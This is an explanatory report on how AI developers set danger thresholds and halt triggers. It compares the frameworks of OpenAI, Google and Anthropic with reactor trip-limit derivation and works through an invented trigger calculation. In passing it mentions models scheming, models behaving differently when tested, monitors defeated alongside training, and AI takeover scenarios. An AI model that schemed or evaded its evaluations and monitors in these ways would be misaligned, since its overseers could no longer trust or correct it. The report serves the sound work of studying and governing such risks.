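Not every threat model leads to a threshold. OpenAI tracks a risk most closely only if it meets five criteria: the path to harm is plausible, tests can measure the capability, and the harm is severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Because the capability must be measurable, a serious danger can go without a threshold if nobody yet knows how to test for it. OpenAI puts some of these dangers, such as AI systems that act for long periods without human direction, in a separate group for further research.

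### One misuse path

Biological weapons show how the steps fit together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups a year try to kill thousands of people with a known agent. Half of them form a workable plan, 1 in 100 of those completes the technical work, and 1 in 5 of those manages to use the result. The expected number of attacks is

10 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.01 a year

or one a century. An AI model that gave every group a workable plan would only double this. A model that raised success at the technical work from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 would multiply it by ten. The technical work stops most groups, so the threshold should describe the capability that would get them through it. A model could also encourage more groups to try, which a threshold on technical help alone would miss.

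All three developers have a threshold of this kind. OpenAI's "High" level for biology applies to models that meaningfully help novices (people with only a basic relevant background) create known threats. Google's applies to models that help actors with low to medium resources. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a lower threshold for models that significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree.

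Anthropic's higher threshold concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. In this threat model, the obstacle for a well-funded team with recent PhDs is recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. An AI model crosses the threshold if it can replace that specialist's expertise from design to use.

The last step is the hardest to get right because developers cannot test the harm itself and must rely on substitutes, such as exams, simulated tasks, and trials in which volunteers attempt harmless work with and without AI. The results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a substantial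 underestimate was low, but errors of this kind make a model look safer than it is.

### What a trial with novices measured

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly tested one part of the threat model. They randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a set of biology tasks in a laboratory, either with AI models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. About 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group, a difference of about one person.

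This is evidence that the models of the time did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. A developer who had tested a model with a written exam might have concluded otherwise, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it.

But so few people finished in either group that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on completion. On the separate task of growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the other group, though this difference was not statistically significant either. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

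The trial also provides little evidence about Anthropic's higher threshold, because the team in that threat model already has trained scientists. The models used in the trial were more than a year old by late 2026, so a developer can use the result to estimate the technical step for older models but needs new evidence for each large advance.

### Thresholds on outcomes, risk, capability and compute

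A developer could attach a threshold to several points along the path from training a model to harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares four:

| Threshold on | What the developer specifies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The amount of computation used to train the model | Some small models may be dangerous and some large ones harmless |
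| Capability | Something the model can do | Harm also depends on who uses the model and how |
| Outcome | An intolerable result, with scenarios in which a model would make it possible | The developer has to judge whether the model is what makes the scenario possible |
| Risk | The highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm | Nobody can yet estimate it reliably |

Compute is the easiest of these to measure, so the Forum suggests it as a first filter for which models need a closer look. Risk is closest to what society cares about. Aviation regulators can limit the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have accident data and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have neither the data nor the understanding for the harms in their frameworks, and most have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise.

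*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests combining the two. Developers would first decide how much risk is too much, use that to help set their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. In the invented example above, suppose society would accept at most 0.02 attacks a year. If nothing else changes, the chance of success at the technical work can rise from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100 before attacks reach that limit, so the threshold belongs at the capability that would cause this rise. Without the limit, a developer can describe a worrying capability but cannot justify setting the threshold there rather than somewhat lower or higher.

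When a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer usually applies a second threshold to the risk that remains after adding safeguards, as the Frontier Model Forum explains. The developer can compare that risk with a fixed or a marginal baseline. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021 or 2023, stays the same as technology advances. A marginal baseline counts only what the new model adds to what is already available, including other companies' models.

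The Forum warns that marginal baselines can lead to "risk creep". If five models in succession each raise a risk by 10 per cent, each increase may look acceptable, but together they raise it by 61 per cent. The argument for marginal baselines is that holding back one model does little good when others offer the same capability with weaker safeguards. Google explicitly takes this into account when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable.

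### Calculating risk with expert estimates

SaferAI, a nonprofit, has tried to calculate the risk in more detail. Its *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of different cyberattacks, each divided into steps. Human experts and AI models simulating experts estimated how an AI with given scores on two hacking benchmarks would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. SaferAI then combined the estimates by repeated random sampling.

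This method addresses a gap in the frameworks by connecting a test score to an amount of harm. A developer could run it backwards to find the score at which the risk becomes unacceptable. The method also shows which estimate matters most, and therefore where a trial would be most useful.

When estimates are multiplied, their errors multiply too. Suppose each of four factors could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction. If all four err the same way, the result is off by a factor of 81 (3⁴). If the errors are independent, the combined range is still about a factor of 9 in each direction, so an estimate of one attack per century could mean anything from one every 11 years to one every 900. The Frontier Model Forum notes that AI risk figures often come from experts rather than historical data, so there is little to narrow the range.

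### AI that speeds up AI research

The derivation is less straightforward for AI that does AI research, because the intolerable outcome is that new dangers appear faster than people can find and control them, rather than a single disaster. In this scenario, AI systems would take over much of the work of improving AI, and the improved systems would speed up the next round, a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement. One obstacle today is the limited supply of skilled researchers, so the capability to watch for is AI that can replace them or greatly increase what they achieve.

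Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* argues that the need for more chips currently restrains competition between companies, because they have to wait for new chips and investment and can roughly observe how much computing power a rival has. Very rapid progress in software would weaken both restraints.

The developers' current thresholds are:

| Developer and level | Capability or effect | What should follow |
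|---|---|---|
| Google, acceleration level 1 | Google has used the model to speed up AI development, and AI progress is substantially faster than historical rates | Security level 3 |
| Google, automation level 1 | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Security level 4 |
| OpenAI, High | The effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls at the High standard |
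| OpenAI, Critical | An agent is superhuman as a research scientist, or a generation of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, automated research | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | A strong argument that neither misuse nor the models' own behaviour will cause a catastrophe |

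Google's wording dates from April 2026 and Anthropic's from July 2026. OpenAI's dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

Anthropic says it chose this kind of capability because automated AI research alone could make all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly. It also considers AI research easier to assess than automation in other fields, such as energy or weapons. OpenAI worries that a major acceleration would overwhelm its oversight, including its ability to keep control of the AI itself. It wants to have made significant progress on the safeguards that its Critical level would require by the time a model reaches the earlier High level.

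Google says its acceleration and full automation levels need different security. It expects acceleration to come from models combined with Google's own systems and ways of working, so a thief who took only the model would gain less. With full automation, a thief with enough computing power could quickly reach far more dangerous capabilities.

These are good reasons to have a threshold, but they do not determine a particular number. Google leaves "substantially" undefined, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a calculation that yields a doubling or a fivefold speed-up. Such a calculation would require knowing how fast progress can be before oversight fails, which nobody has measured.

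The consequences differ too. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has presented the safeguards in the table's last row as recommendations for the whole industry. It will not commit to following them alone because, it argues, a pause by one careful developer could leave the least careful ones to set the pace. It still promises to delay development if necessary when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

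### How far apart the thresholds are

Anthropic illustrates a doubling of progress with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and improve their algorithms so that each unit of it achieves 3 times as much. The effective scale of their models grows by

3 × 3 = 9 times a year

Doubling the rate means fitting two years of this into one, so the effective scale grows 9 × 9 = 81 times.

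AI researchers can improve algorithms more easily than they can build chip factories. If computing power still grows only threefold, better algorithms must supply the rest:

81 ÷ 3 = 27 = 3³

Algorithms would have to improve three times as fast as before. Forethought proposes setting a threshold at the point where AI could triple the speed of software progress, so under these assumptions the two thresholds are the same.

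OpenAI's fivefold speed-up is much further away. Five years of normal progress multiplies effective scale by 9⁵, or 59,049. Dividing by 3 leaves 19,683, or 3⁹, so algorithms would have to improve nine times as fast. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI measures the time between generations of models rather than effective scale, but it suggests that one company could consider the danger level reached long before another did.

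Evidence about how much work AI does will not settle the question either. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its AI agents did three days' work for every day its human researchers did, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. If an AI day is worth as much as a human day, the total is four times the human work alone. What this does to progress depends on how quickly returns diminish:

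| If the speed of algorithmic progress grows with | Algorithms improve | Overall progress in Anthropic's example |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of research work | 2 times as fast | 1.5 times the normal rate |
| Research work itself | 4 times as fast | 2.5 times the normal rate |

The same measurement falls below Anthropic's threshold in the first row and above it in the second. Anthropic revised its policy in April 2026 with this difference in mind. The earlier wording, about compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, could have meant either faster progress or more productive researchers. The revision clarified that it meant faster progress (Anthropic, 2026).

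It also has to compare current progress with what would have happened without significant help from AI. That comparison gets harder every year because the last period without such help is longer ago.

### Early-warning margins

Developers need time to prepare before a model reaches a critical level, so Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below those levels. These should give warning if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response.

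The right margin depends on the speed of progress. If a model's test score rises by 5 points a month and Google tests every three months, the alert threshold must be at least 15 points below the critical level. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, the model crosses that margin in six weeks. Google says it may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds when progress speeds up, but it gives no figure for the margin. It may also move an alert threshold if a model reaches it while still far from the critical level. Moving the threshold is reasonable if the first estimate was poor, but it lets the people who want to continue decide that the threshold was too low.

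OpenAI has no separate alert threshold for self-improvement, though its High level gives some warning of the Critical level. OpenAI calls the superhuman research agent a leading indicator. The fivefold speed-up is a lagging indicator because it must last for several months. Three months at that speed would bring, before the indicator was met, as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 pace.

Anthropic's first policy mentioned a numerical margin, a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. By October 2024, the company had found that it could not predict capabilities with its techniques confidently enough to set such a margin. It relied instead on observation and rough predictions, and thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly. The current policy applies when Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling of progress, so a forecast could provide warning. Anthropic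 also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

### Judging whether a model has crossed

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. It had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as reaching the lower threshold for known weapons. So Anthropic had to decide whether a well-funded team could use Mythos 5.2 in place of a leading specialist.

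No test answers that question directly. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations would, so it has to combine test results and expert opinion into an argument. It revised the wording of this threshold as recently as May 2026 to match the threat model better.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with the judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. Missing such a change is a serious problem for any margin based on past models. A developer can see the threshold approaching if each model is slightly better than the last, but if one model suddenly acquires an ability that its predecessors lacked, the earlier models' scores will have given little warning, and tests designed around those models' weaknesses may not look for it.

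A developer can partly allow for this by acting before it is sure that a model meets a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI had not shown that its upcoming model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but it concluded that it "cannot rule out" such capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that this finding and a separate security incident had led the company to slow down. It paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. Because OpenAI had treated the uncertain result as a warning, it had more than three weeks to start strengthening its safeguards before the confirmation.

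Under the Preparedness Framework, a Critical finding calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. In August, OpenAI kept many tasks paused but continued some training of Astra under new security requirements. It had to decide during the event what those safeguards should be, and it announced that it would revise the framework.

The judgement on self-improvement may be harder to trust because OpenAI has more at stake. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists building an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main goals, and success would bring it close to its own Critical threshold. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has not defined "superhuman research-scientist" and that self-improvement was the only tracked category without outside evaluators when the company assessed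 GPT-5.5. It proposes that independent bodies decide when a model has crossed a threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticises Google for still relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

### A wait triggered by each new model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a rule that would depend less on such judgements. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines principles for American legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A developer that produced a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

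The wait would apply without anyone first having to show that the model could automate research or had doubled the rate of progress. It would apply even if tests had missed a dangerous ability, and would give evaluators time to look for one. This partly answers Mowshowitz's concern about step changes, because a sudden jump in capability would itself trigger the wait.

The rule would still need a definition of "much stronger". If it compared each model only with the one before, a developer could avoid the wait by making many small improvements. Comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait would prevent this, but regulators would need a common measure of capability.

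Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving the capabilities of future models. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and imagines that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a decisive level of capability. Over six generations, 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, and the proposed legal waits to between 12 and 18 months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with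 China. If so, even the legal waits would be too short, however well regulators defined the trigger.

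## Whether an AI trigger level can be derived like a reactor trip limit

A halt in AI development protects people only if it starts early enough. Reactor engineers decide how early to act by working back from the point of damage, and an AI developer or regulator could try the same. The result would be an AI trigger level, the measured value at which a pause or other protective action would start.

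Each part of the reactor derivation has some counterpart in AI, but several of the matches are weak:

| Reactor analysis | Nearest AI counterpart | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criterion | A harm, or a pace of progress, that must not occur | Weak: no experiment shows where harm begins |
| Event list | Threat models | Weak: nobody can show that the list covers the worst cases |
| Bounding starting conditions | Strong elicitation | Fair: same aim, but the worst case is unknown |
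| Single failure | Assumed failure of the most important safeguard | Fair: safeguards may fail together |
| Delay before the rods take effect | Time from a test result to a complete halt | Weak: nobody has timed a complete halt |
| Analytical limit | True capability at which the halt must begin | Fair: only as good as the inputs above |
| Trip setpoint | AI trigger level, with an allowance for test error | Fair: the size of the error is uncertain |

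### Elicitation and failed safeguards

A reactor at an indicated 100 per cent power may really be at 102 per cent, so the analysis starts from 102. An AI model can likewise be more capable than its scores suggest if the elicitation is weak, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges.

*AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows what a bounding case might look like. A developer using the template may conclude that a model lacks an ability only if the model still fails after the kind of effort a malicious actor with full access might make. That effort could include extra training on harmful tasks, better tools, and several AI agents working together.

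The reactor's 2 per cent comes from the known accuracy of a flow meter. There is no comparable figure for elicitation, because someone may find a better technique after the tests are over. METR's template therefore requires new tests at least every six months. Of the twelve company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), only seven address full elicitation.

To apply the single-failure assumption, an analyst would assume that one safeguard fails and check whether the others are enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on training models not to scheme, meaning not to pursue hidden aims. The training could reduce scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. An analyst following reactor practice would still study the case in which this training fails, and would require that another safeguard, such as monitoring,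 be able to prevent harm on its own.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to the reactor method. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers must set a safety margin that allows for gaps in their evaluations and for the risk that someone gets around the safeguards. However, a single new technique might defeat both a model's training and a monitor built from the same model. An analyst who assumes only one failure would miss this, just as they would miss a common-cause failure in a reactor.

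### What published comparisons conclude

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Many are about the atomic bomb, arms races and international agencies. Work on domestic safety regulation, the area closest to trip limits, is relatively new.

Critics of the analogy object that AI is software with many uses, that private companies lead its development, and that it changes too fast. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published in AI Frontiers, argues that people can copy technical knowledge indefinitely, whereas nuclear technology depends on scarce materials. These are mainly objections to treaties and inspections modeled on nuclear ones. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where a nuclear policy would not work for AI, because we can learn from why it would fail.

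*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) examines five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and finds that all of them combine worst-case analysis, the kind behind trip limits, with estimates of probability. The paper recommends the same combination for AI but considers the worst-case part unworkable for today's models. Engineers design a reactor's parts and know the physical laws that govern them, whereas developers produce an AI model by fitting billions of numbers to data and have no blueprint of how it works inside.

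To see where the reactor method breaks down, it helps to write its argument as five premises:

1. A measurable variable tracks the danger.
2. Experiments show where damage begins.
3. A finite set of events bounds the rest.
4. A tested model links the variable to the damage.
5. The protective action brings a safe state within a known time.

A trip at the analytical limit protects the fuel if all five are true. An analyst can still calculate a limit when any of them is false, but the plant may not be safe when it trips there.

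### A measurable variable tracks the danger

Touzet and colleagues regard capability scores, the obvious variable for a trigger level, as inputs to a risk calculation rather than measures of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly describes capability thresholds as a stand-in for the likelihood and severity of harm.

One of the better candidates is the research speed-up, the factor by which help from AI multiplies the pace of AI progress. It is closely related to one danger, because faster progress leaves people less time to find and fix problems, but it is hard to measure. After an 11-week investigation of Anthropic using internal data and staff interviews, METR reported in November 2026 that a combined test score for the company's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

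The uncertainty is large. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR's 95 per cent range was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. For comparison, the combined error in the AP1000's power trip is about 8 per cent of full power.

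People can also disagree about whether a company has crossed a threshold even when they agree on its wording. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold, a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that the company had already crossed it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree. Anthropic's threshold may not be that specific, although Cotra had seen only the redacted version of METR's report. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had criticised an earlier version of the threshold for defining the acceleration quite precisely without explaining how Anthropic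 would measure it.

Models may also recognise tests and behave differently in them, so readings can mislead.

Reactor instruments do not measure the danger directly either. No gauge shows the DNBR, so Westinghouse's trips use the coolant's temperature rise. An indirect variable is good enough if it is dependably related to the danger and the size of its error is known. The research speed-up may be dependably related to the danger, but the size of its error is not yet known. Several independent measures would help, just as reactors have trips on flux, pressure and flow. Researchers from GovAI and Oxford have proposed 14 metrics of how far AI has automated AI research, according to daily.dev's *Import AI 448*, a newsletter summary.

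### Experiments show where damage begins

Exxon Nuclear could base its DNBR limit on hundreds of heated-rod tests, but nobody can run a series of tests that each speed up AI research until people lose control of it. Touzet and colleagues point out that loss of control is one of the risks that nobody can test directly, and that it is very hard even to identify which observable features of an AI system indicate catastrophic risk.

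The reactor criterion, however, marks a change in boiling that comes before damage and that a laboratory can produce safely. AI developers could look for a similar early sign, for example by planting known errors in research done by AI and measuring how many the human reviewers catch as each reviewer's workload grows. If reviewers caught nearly all the errors at five times the normal workload but only half at ten times, developers would have some evidence for a criterion between the two. They would still not know how far missed errors are from a disaster. Reactor engineers have a similar gap between the change in boiling and a leaking rod, but they can study it by heating a rod further.

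In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute object to AI developers deciding how much risk is acceptable. In their account, nuclear engineers calculated risks, but democratic institutions decided how much risk to accept. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, recommended an upper bound for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in daily life. Society has not agreed on such a figure for AI, so developers have set their own thresholds, which Khlaaf and Myers West say give AI systems "a veneer of safety".

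They also reject comparisons between AI and the nuclear arms race, partly because AI is not itself a weapon. But they want AI in defence and other critical systems to meet the standards that grew out of nuclear safety methods.

This is a good reason for someone other than the developers to choose the criterion. Analysts need not give up the derivation, because they can work back from a limit set by a legislature just as well as from one set by a company. The EU's code partly restricts developers' discretion. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers may choose how much risk to accept but must do so in advance, so they cannot relax the standard when a release is due.

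### A finite set of events bounds the rest

The NRC's review plan lists 31 examples of upsets and accidents, and a reactor analyst can often argue that one event is worse than all the others of its type. Touzet and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this for AI, because a general-purpose model can behave in a vast number of ways, new models may have unexpected abilities, and a model may get around a rule that looked sound.

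Deliberate misuse makes the list even harder to complete, because an attacker, unlike a sticking valve, looks for the weakest point in a safety system. The Frontier Model Forum notes that AI frameworks focus on misuse more than risk management in other sectors does.

One answer is to decide where the list ends, without proving that it is complete. According to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), the financial sector uses "design basis threats", much as the nuclear industry has a design basis. A regulator could specify an attacker's skills, money and time, and require developers to show that their safeguards would hold against that attacker. This makes the analysis manageable, but it gives no assurance against a stronger attacker.

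*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) takes the method that nuclear analysts use to trace and quantify sequences of events that could damage the core, and adapts it to AI. According to the paper, this is difficult because AI systems adapt to new contexts and are hard to understand. A more systematic search would probably find paths to harm that informal threat modelling misses, but it could not show that none remained.

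A trigger based on the research speed-up would also cover some events that nobody had listed, because it responds to fast progress whatever the cause, just as a reactor's flux trip responds to any power surge. It would not cover dangers that do not depend on fast progress, such as the misuse of a model people already have. Those dangers would need their own triggers.

### A tested model links the variable to the damage

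Reactor analysts can compare their computer programs with experiments and records of real trips, but AI developers have little comparable experience to draw on. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) explains that machine learning did not particularly need robust risk assessment until recently, because earlier systems posed no meaningful threat.

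The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published one of the more detailed models of how AI speeds up its own development. Its forecasts have moved a great deal in a year:

- In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups along the way.
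- By April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster had moved the median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August, the group judged that AI progress was running at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, its scenario from 2025.
- In November, after METR's report, it found that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the same scenario.

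The group deserves credit for publishing its errors, and some of these figures measure different things. But if a reactor program's predictions changed this much, the NRC would be very unlikely to accept a trip limit based on them.

A trigger calculation has to predict much less than these forecasts do. It only has to predict how far the speed-up will grow during the halt, which may last a few months. Developers could record such a prediction every quarter and then compare it with what happened. After two or three years they would know the typical error, if the pace of change allowed them that much time.

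They would still have no tested model of the last step, from a given speed-up to harm. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that developers make a full argument for safety before passing each threshold, but says that nobody can yet do this for models significantly more advanced than today's.

### The protective action brings a safe state within a known time

In a reactor trip, the rods fall in about 2.5 seconds, and technicians measure the delays before they fall. A halt in AI development requires someone to confirm the test result, executives to agree, and staff to stop training runs and withdraw AI agents from research. In METR's template, a developer halts further frontier development if it cannot confirm within four weeks that its security is adequate, so a month might pass before the halt begins. At the end of 2025, eight of the twelve company policies that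 METR compared had conditions for halting development.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, warns that even well-understood protection functions may remain hard to validate if engineers cannot adequately test them. OpenAI's two-week pause on one type of training in August 2026 showed that a developer can stop part of its work, but some training continued. A company could learn more from drills in which it stops all frontier research for a day without notice, times each step, and looks for teams or automated systems that carried on.

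It is less clear that a halt would lead to a safe state. A tripped reactor still gives off heat and needs cooling, but the heat declines predictably. After a halt, the company's existing models remain just as capable, so it must keep securing and monitoring them. A halt at one company can stop the speed-up there, but not worldwide unless the other leading developers halt too.

### A trigger calculated from invented numbers

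Even with doubtful inputs, the calculation is useful because it shows how much each one matters. All the values in this example are invented:

- Harm begins when AI makes research progress 10 times as fast as it would be without AI.
- The speed-up doubles every 4 months.
- A complete halt takes 3 months, and the speed-up keeps growing until the end.
- Tests understate the speed-up by a factor of 1.5.

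The reactor formula subtracts the overshoot from the criterion. Here the growth is exponential, so the analyst divides instead:

true speed-up when the halt must start = 10 ÷ 2^(3/4) ≈ 10 ÷ 1.68 ≈ 5.9

This corresponds to the analytical limit. A further division allows for the test error:

measured trigger = 5.9 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 4.0

So the company would have to start its halt when its tests showed a fourfold speed-up, although harm begins at ten. The result changes with the doubling time:

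| Doubling time | Speed-up when the halt must start | Measured trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 3 months | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 4 months | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| 6 months | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| 12 months | 8.4 | 5.6 |

Halving the doubling time from 4 months to 2 lowers the trigger from 4.0 to 2.4. Halving the point of harm from 10 to 5, or doubling the test error from 1.5 to 3, lowers it from 4.0 to 2.0. For a three-month halt, the point of harm and the test error therefore matter more than the doubling time.

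This changes if the halt is slow. Once it lasts longer than about 1.4 doubling times, a small percentage error in the doubling time has more effect than the same error in the point of harm. With a six-month halt and a two-month doubling time, the measured trigger is

10 ÷ 2^(6/2) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.8

The halt would have to start at a true speed-up of only 1.25, when the tests would still suggest that AI was slowing research down. A company that relied on these tests would start the halt too late. Reactor designers face the same problem when the highest safe trip value falls below the range of normal operation. The company would need a faster way to stop or a more accurate test.

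### Where the evidence could come from

Evidence on the doubling time is the easiest to collect. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated how much AI sped up their coding. The estimate rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The forecasters track the amount by which the speedup exceeds 1, which grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, implying a doubling time of about 2 months. They corrected this to about 3.5 months because the model in use at the time was unusually good for its date, and Kokotajlo's own central estimate was 5 months.

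Staff probably overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. But if they overestimate the part of the speed-up above 1 by the same proportion each time, the doubling time is still right. In the example, doubling times of 2 to 5 months give triggers of 2.4 to 4.4. If only the part above 1 doubles every four months, the trigger is 4.2 instead of 4.0, so the choice of growth curve makes little difference here.

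The growth might also slow. However, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic had redacted some of the material.

The test error is much less certain. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that AI sped up their coding 4 times, while a METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. Coding is only one part of research, so neither figure measures the research speed-up. But a company with a trigger of 4.0 would have halted in April 2026 if it relied on the survey, and would have been far below its trigger if it relied on the study. More trials that randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI could narrow this gap, if the company required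 all its researchers to take part.

Drills could provide the halt time. The point of harm would have to come from experiments on human oversight, like the one with planted errors, and from a public decision about how much risk to accept. The point of harm is one of the two inputs that most affect the trigger, and it has the least evidence behind it.

Suppose a company's tests already show a speed-up of 1.7, the figure that Lifland and colleagues inferred for Anthropic. If the speed-up doubled every four months, it would reach the trigger of 4.0 in about five months. If it doubled every two months, it would reach the lower trigger of 2.4 in less than a month. If the faster growth is at all plausible, the company has little time to gather better evidence before it needs a trigger.

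### Whether a rough trigger is better than none

METR's template treats simple benchmarks as only an approximate guide to dangerous abilities, so it sets its thresholds low. The invented example shows why this makes sense. If the company allows for a test error of 1.5 but the tests are accurate, it halts at a true speed-up of 4.0 instead of 5.9, about 2.3 months too early. If the tests understate the speed-up by a factor of 3, the true speed-up is already about 12 when they show 4.0, and harm has begun before the halt. A delay of a few months is usually easier to repair than that harm.

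How much this matters depends on how near one thinks the danger is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. On that view, developers should halt now, and calculating a trigger mainly wastes time. Someone who thinks the danger is decades away would see each early halt as a real loss, especially if competitors carried on.

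Conversely, people might trust the number too much. Touzet and colleagues favour quantitative estimates but warn that people give undue weight to figures that look precise. A trigger of "4.0" looks as precise as a reactor setpoint, although its most important input is a guess. According to its policy as quoted by METR, Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible while understanding of AI risk is still developing. Needless pauses could also do harm. If a company halted twice and found nothing wrong, its staff and investors might not accept a third halt, even if it was necessary.

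Reactor history partly supports the rough trigger. After Three Mile Island, owners of Babcock & Wilcox plants lowered their high-pressure trips without waiting for a full study, and raised them again once they had the data to justify it. The early setting was too cautious, but it did not discredit trips. But the NRC could apply its demands to every plant of that type, so no owner lost business to a rival that ignored them. A trigger that one AI company adopts alone would be much easier to abandon.

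Milder first steps, like the automatic load reduction that comes before a trip in Westinghouse plants, would make a false alarm less disruptive. An AI developer could call in outside evaluators and postpone its largest training run when the measured speed-up reaches 3, and halt when it reaches 4.

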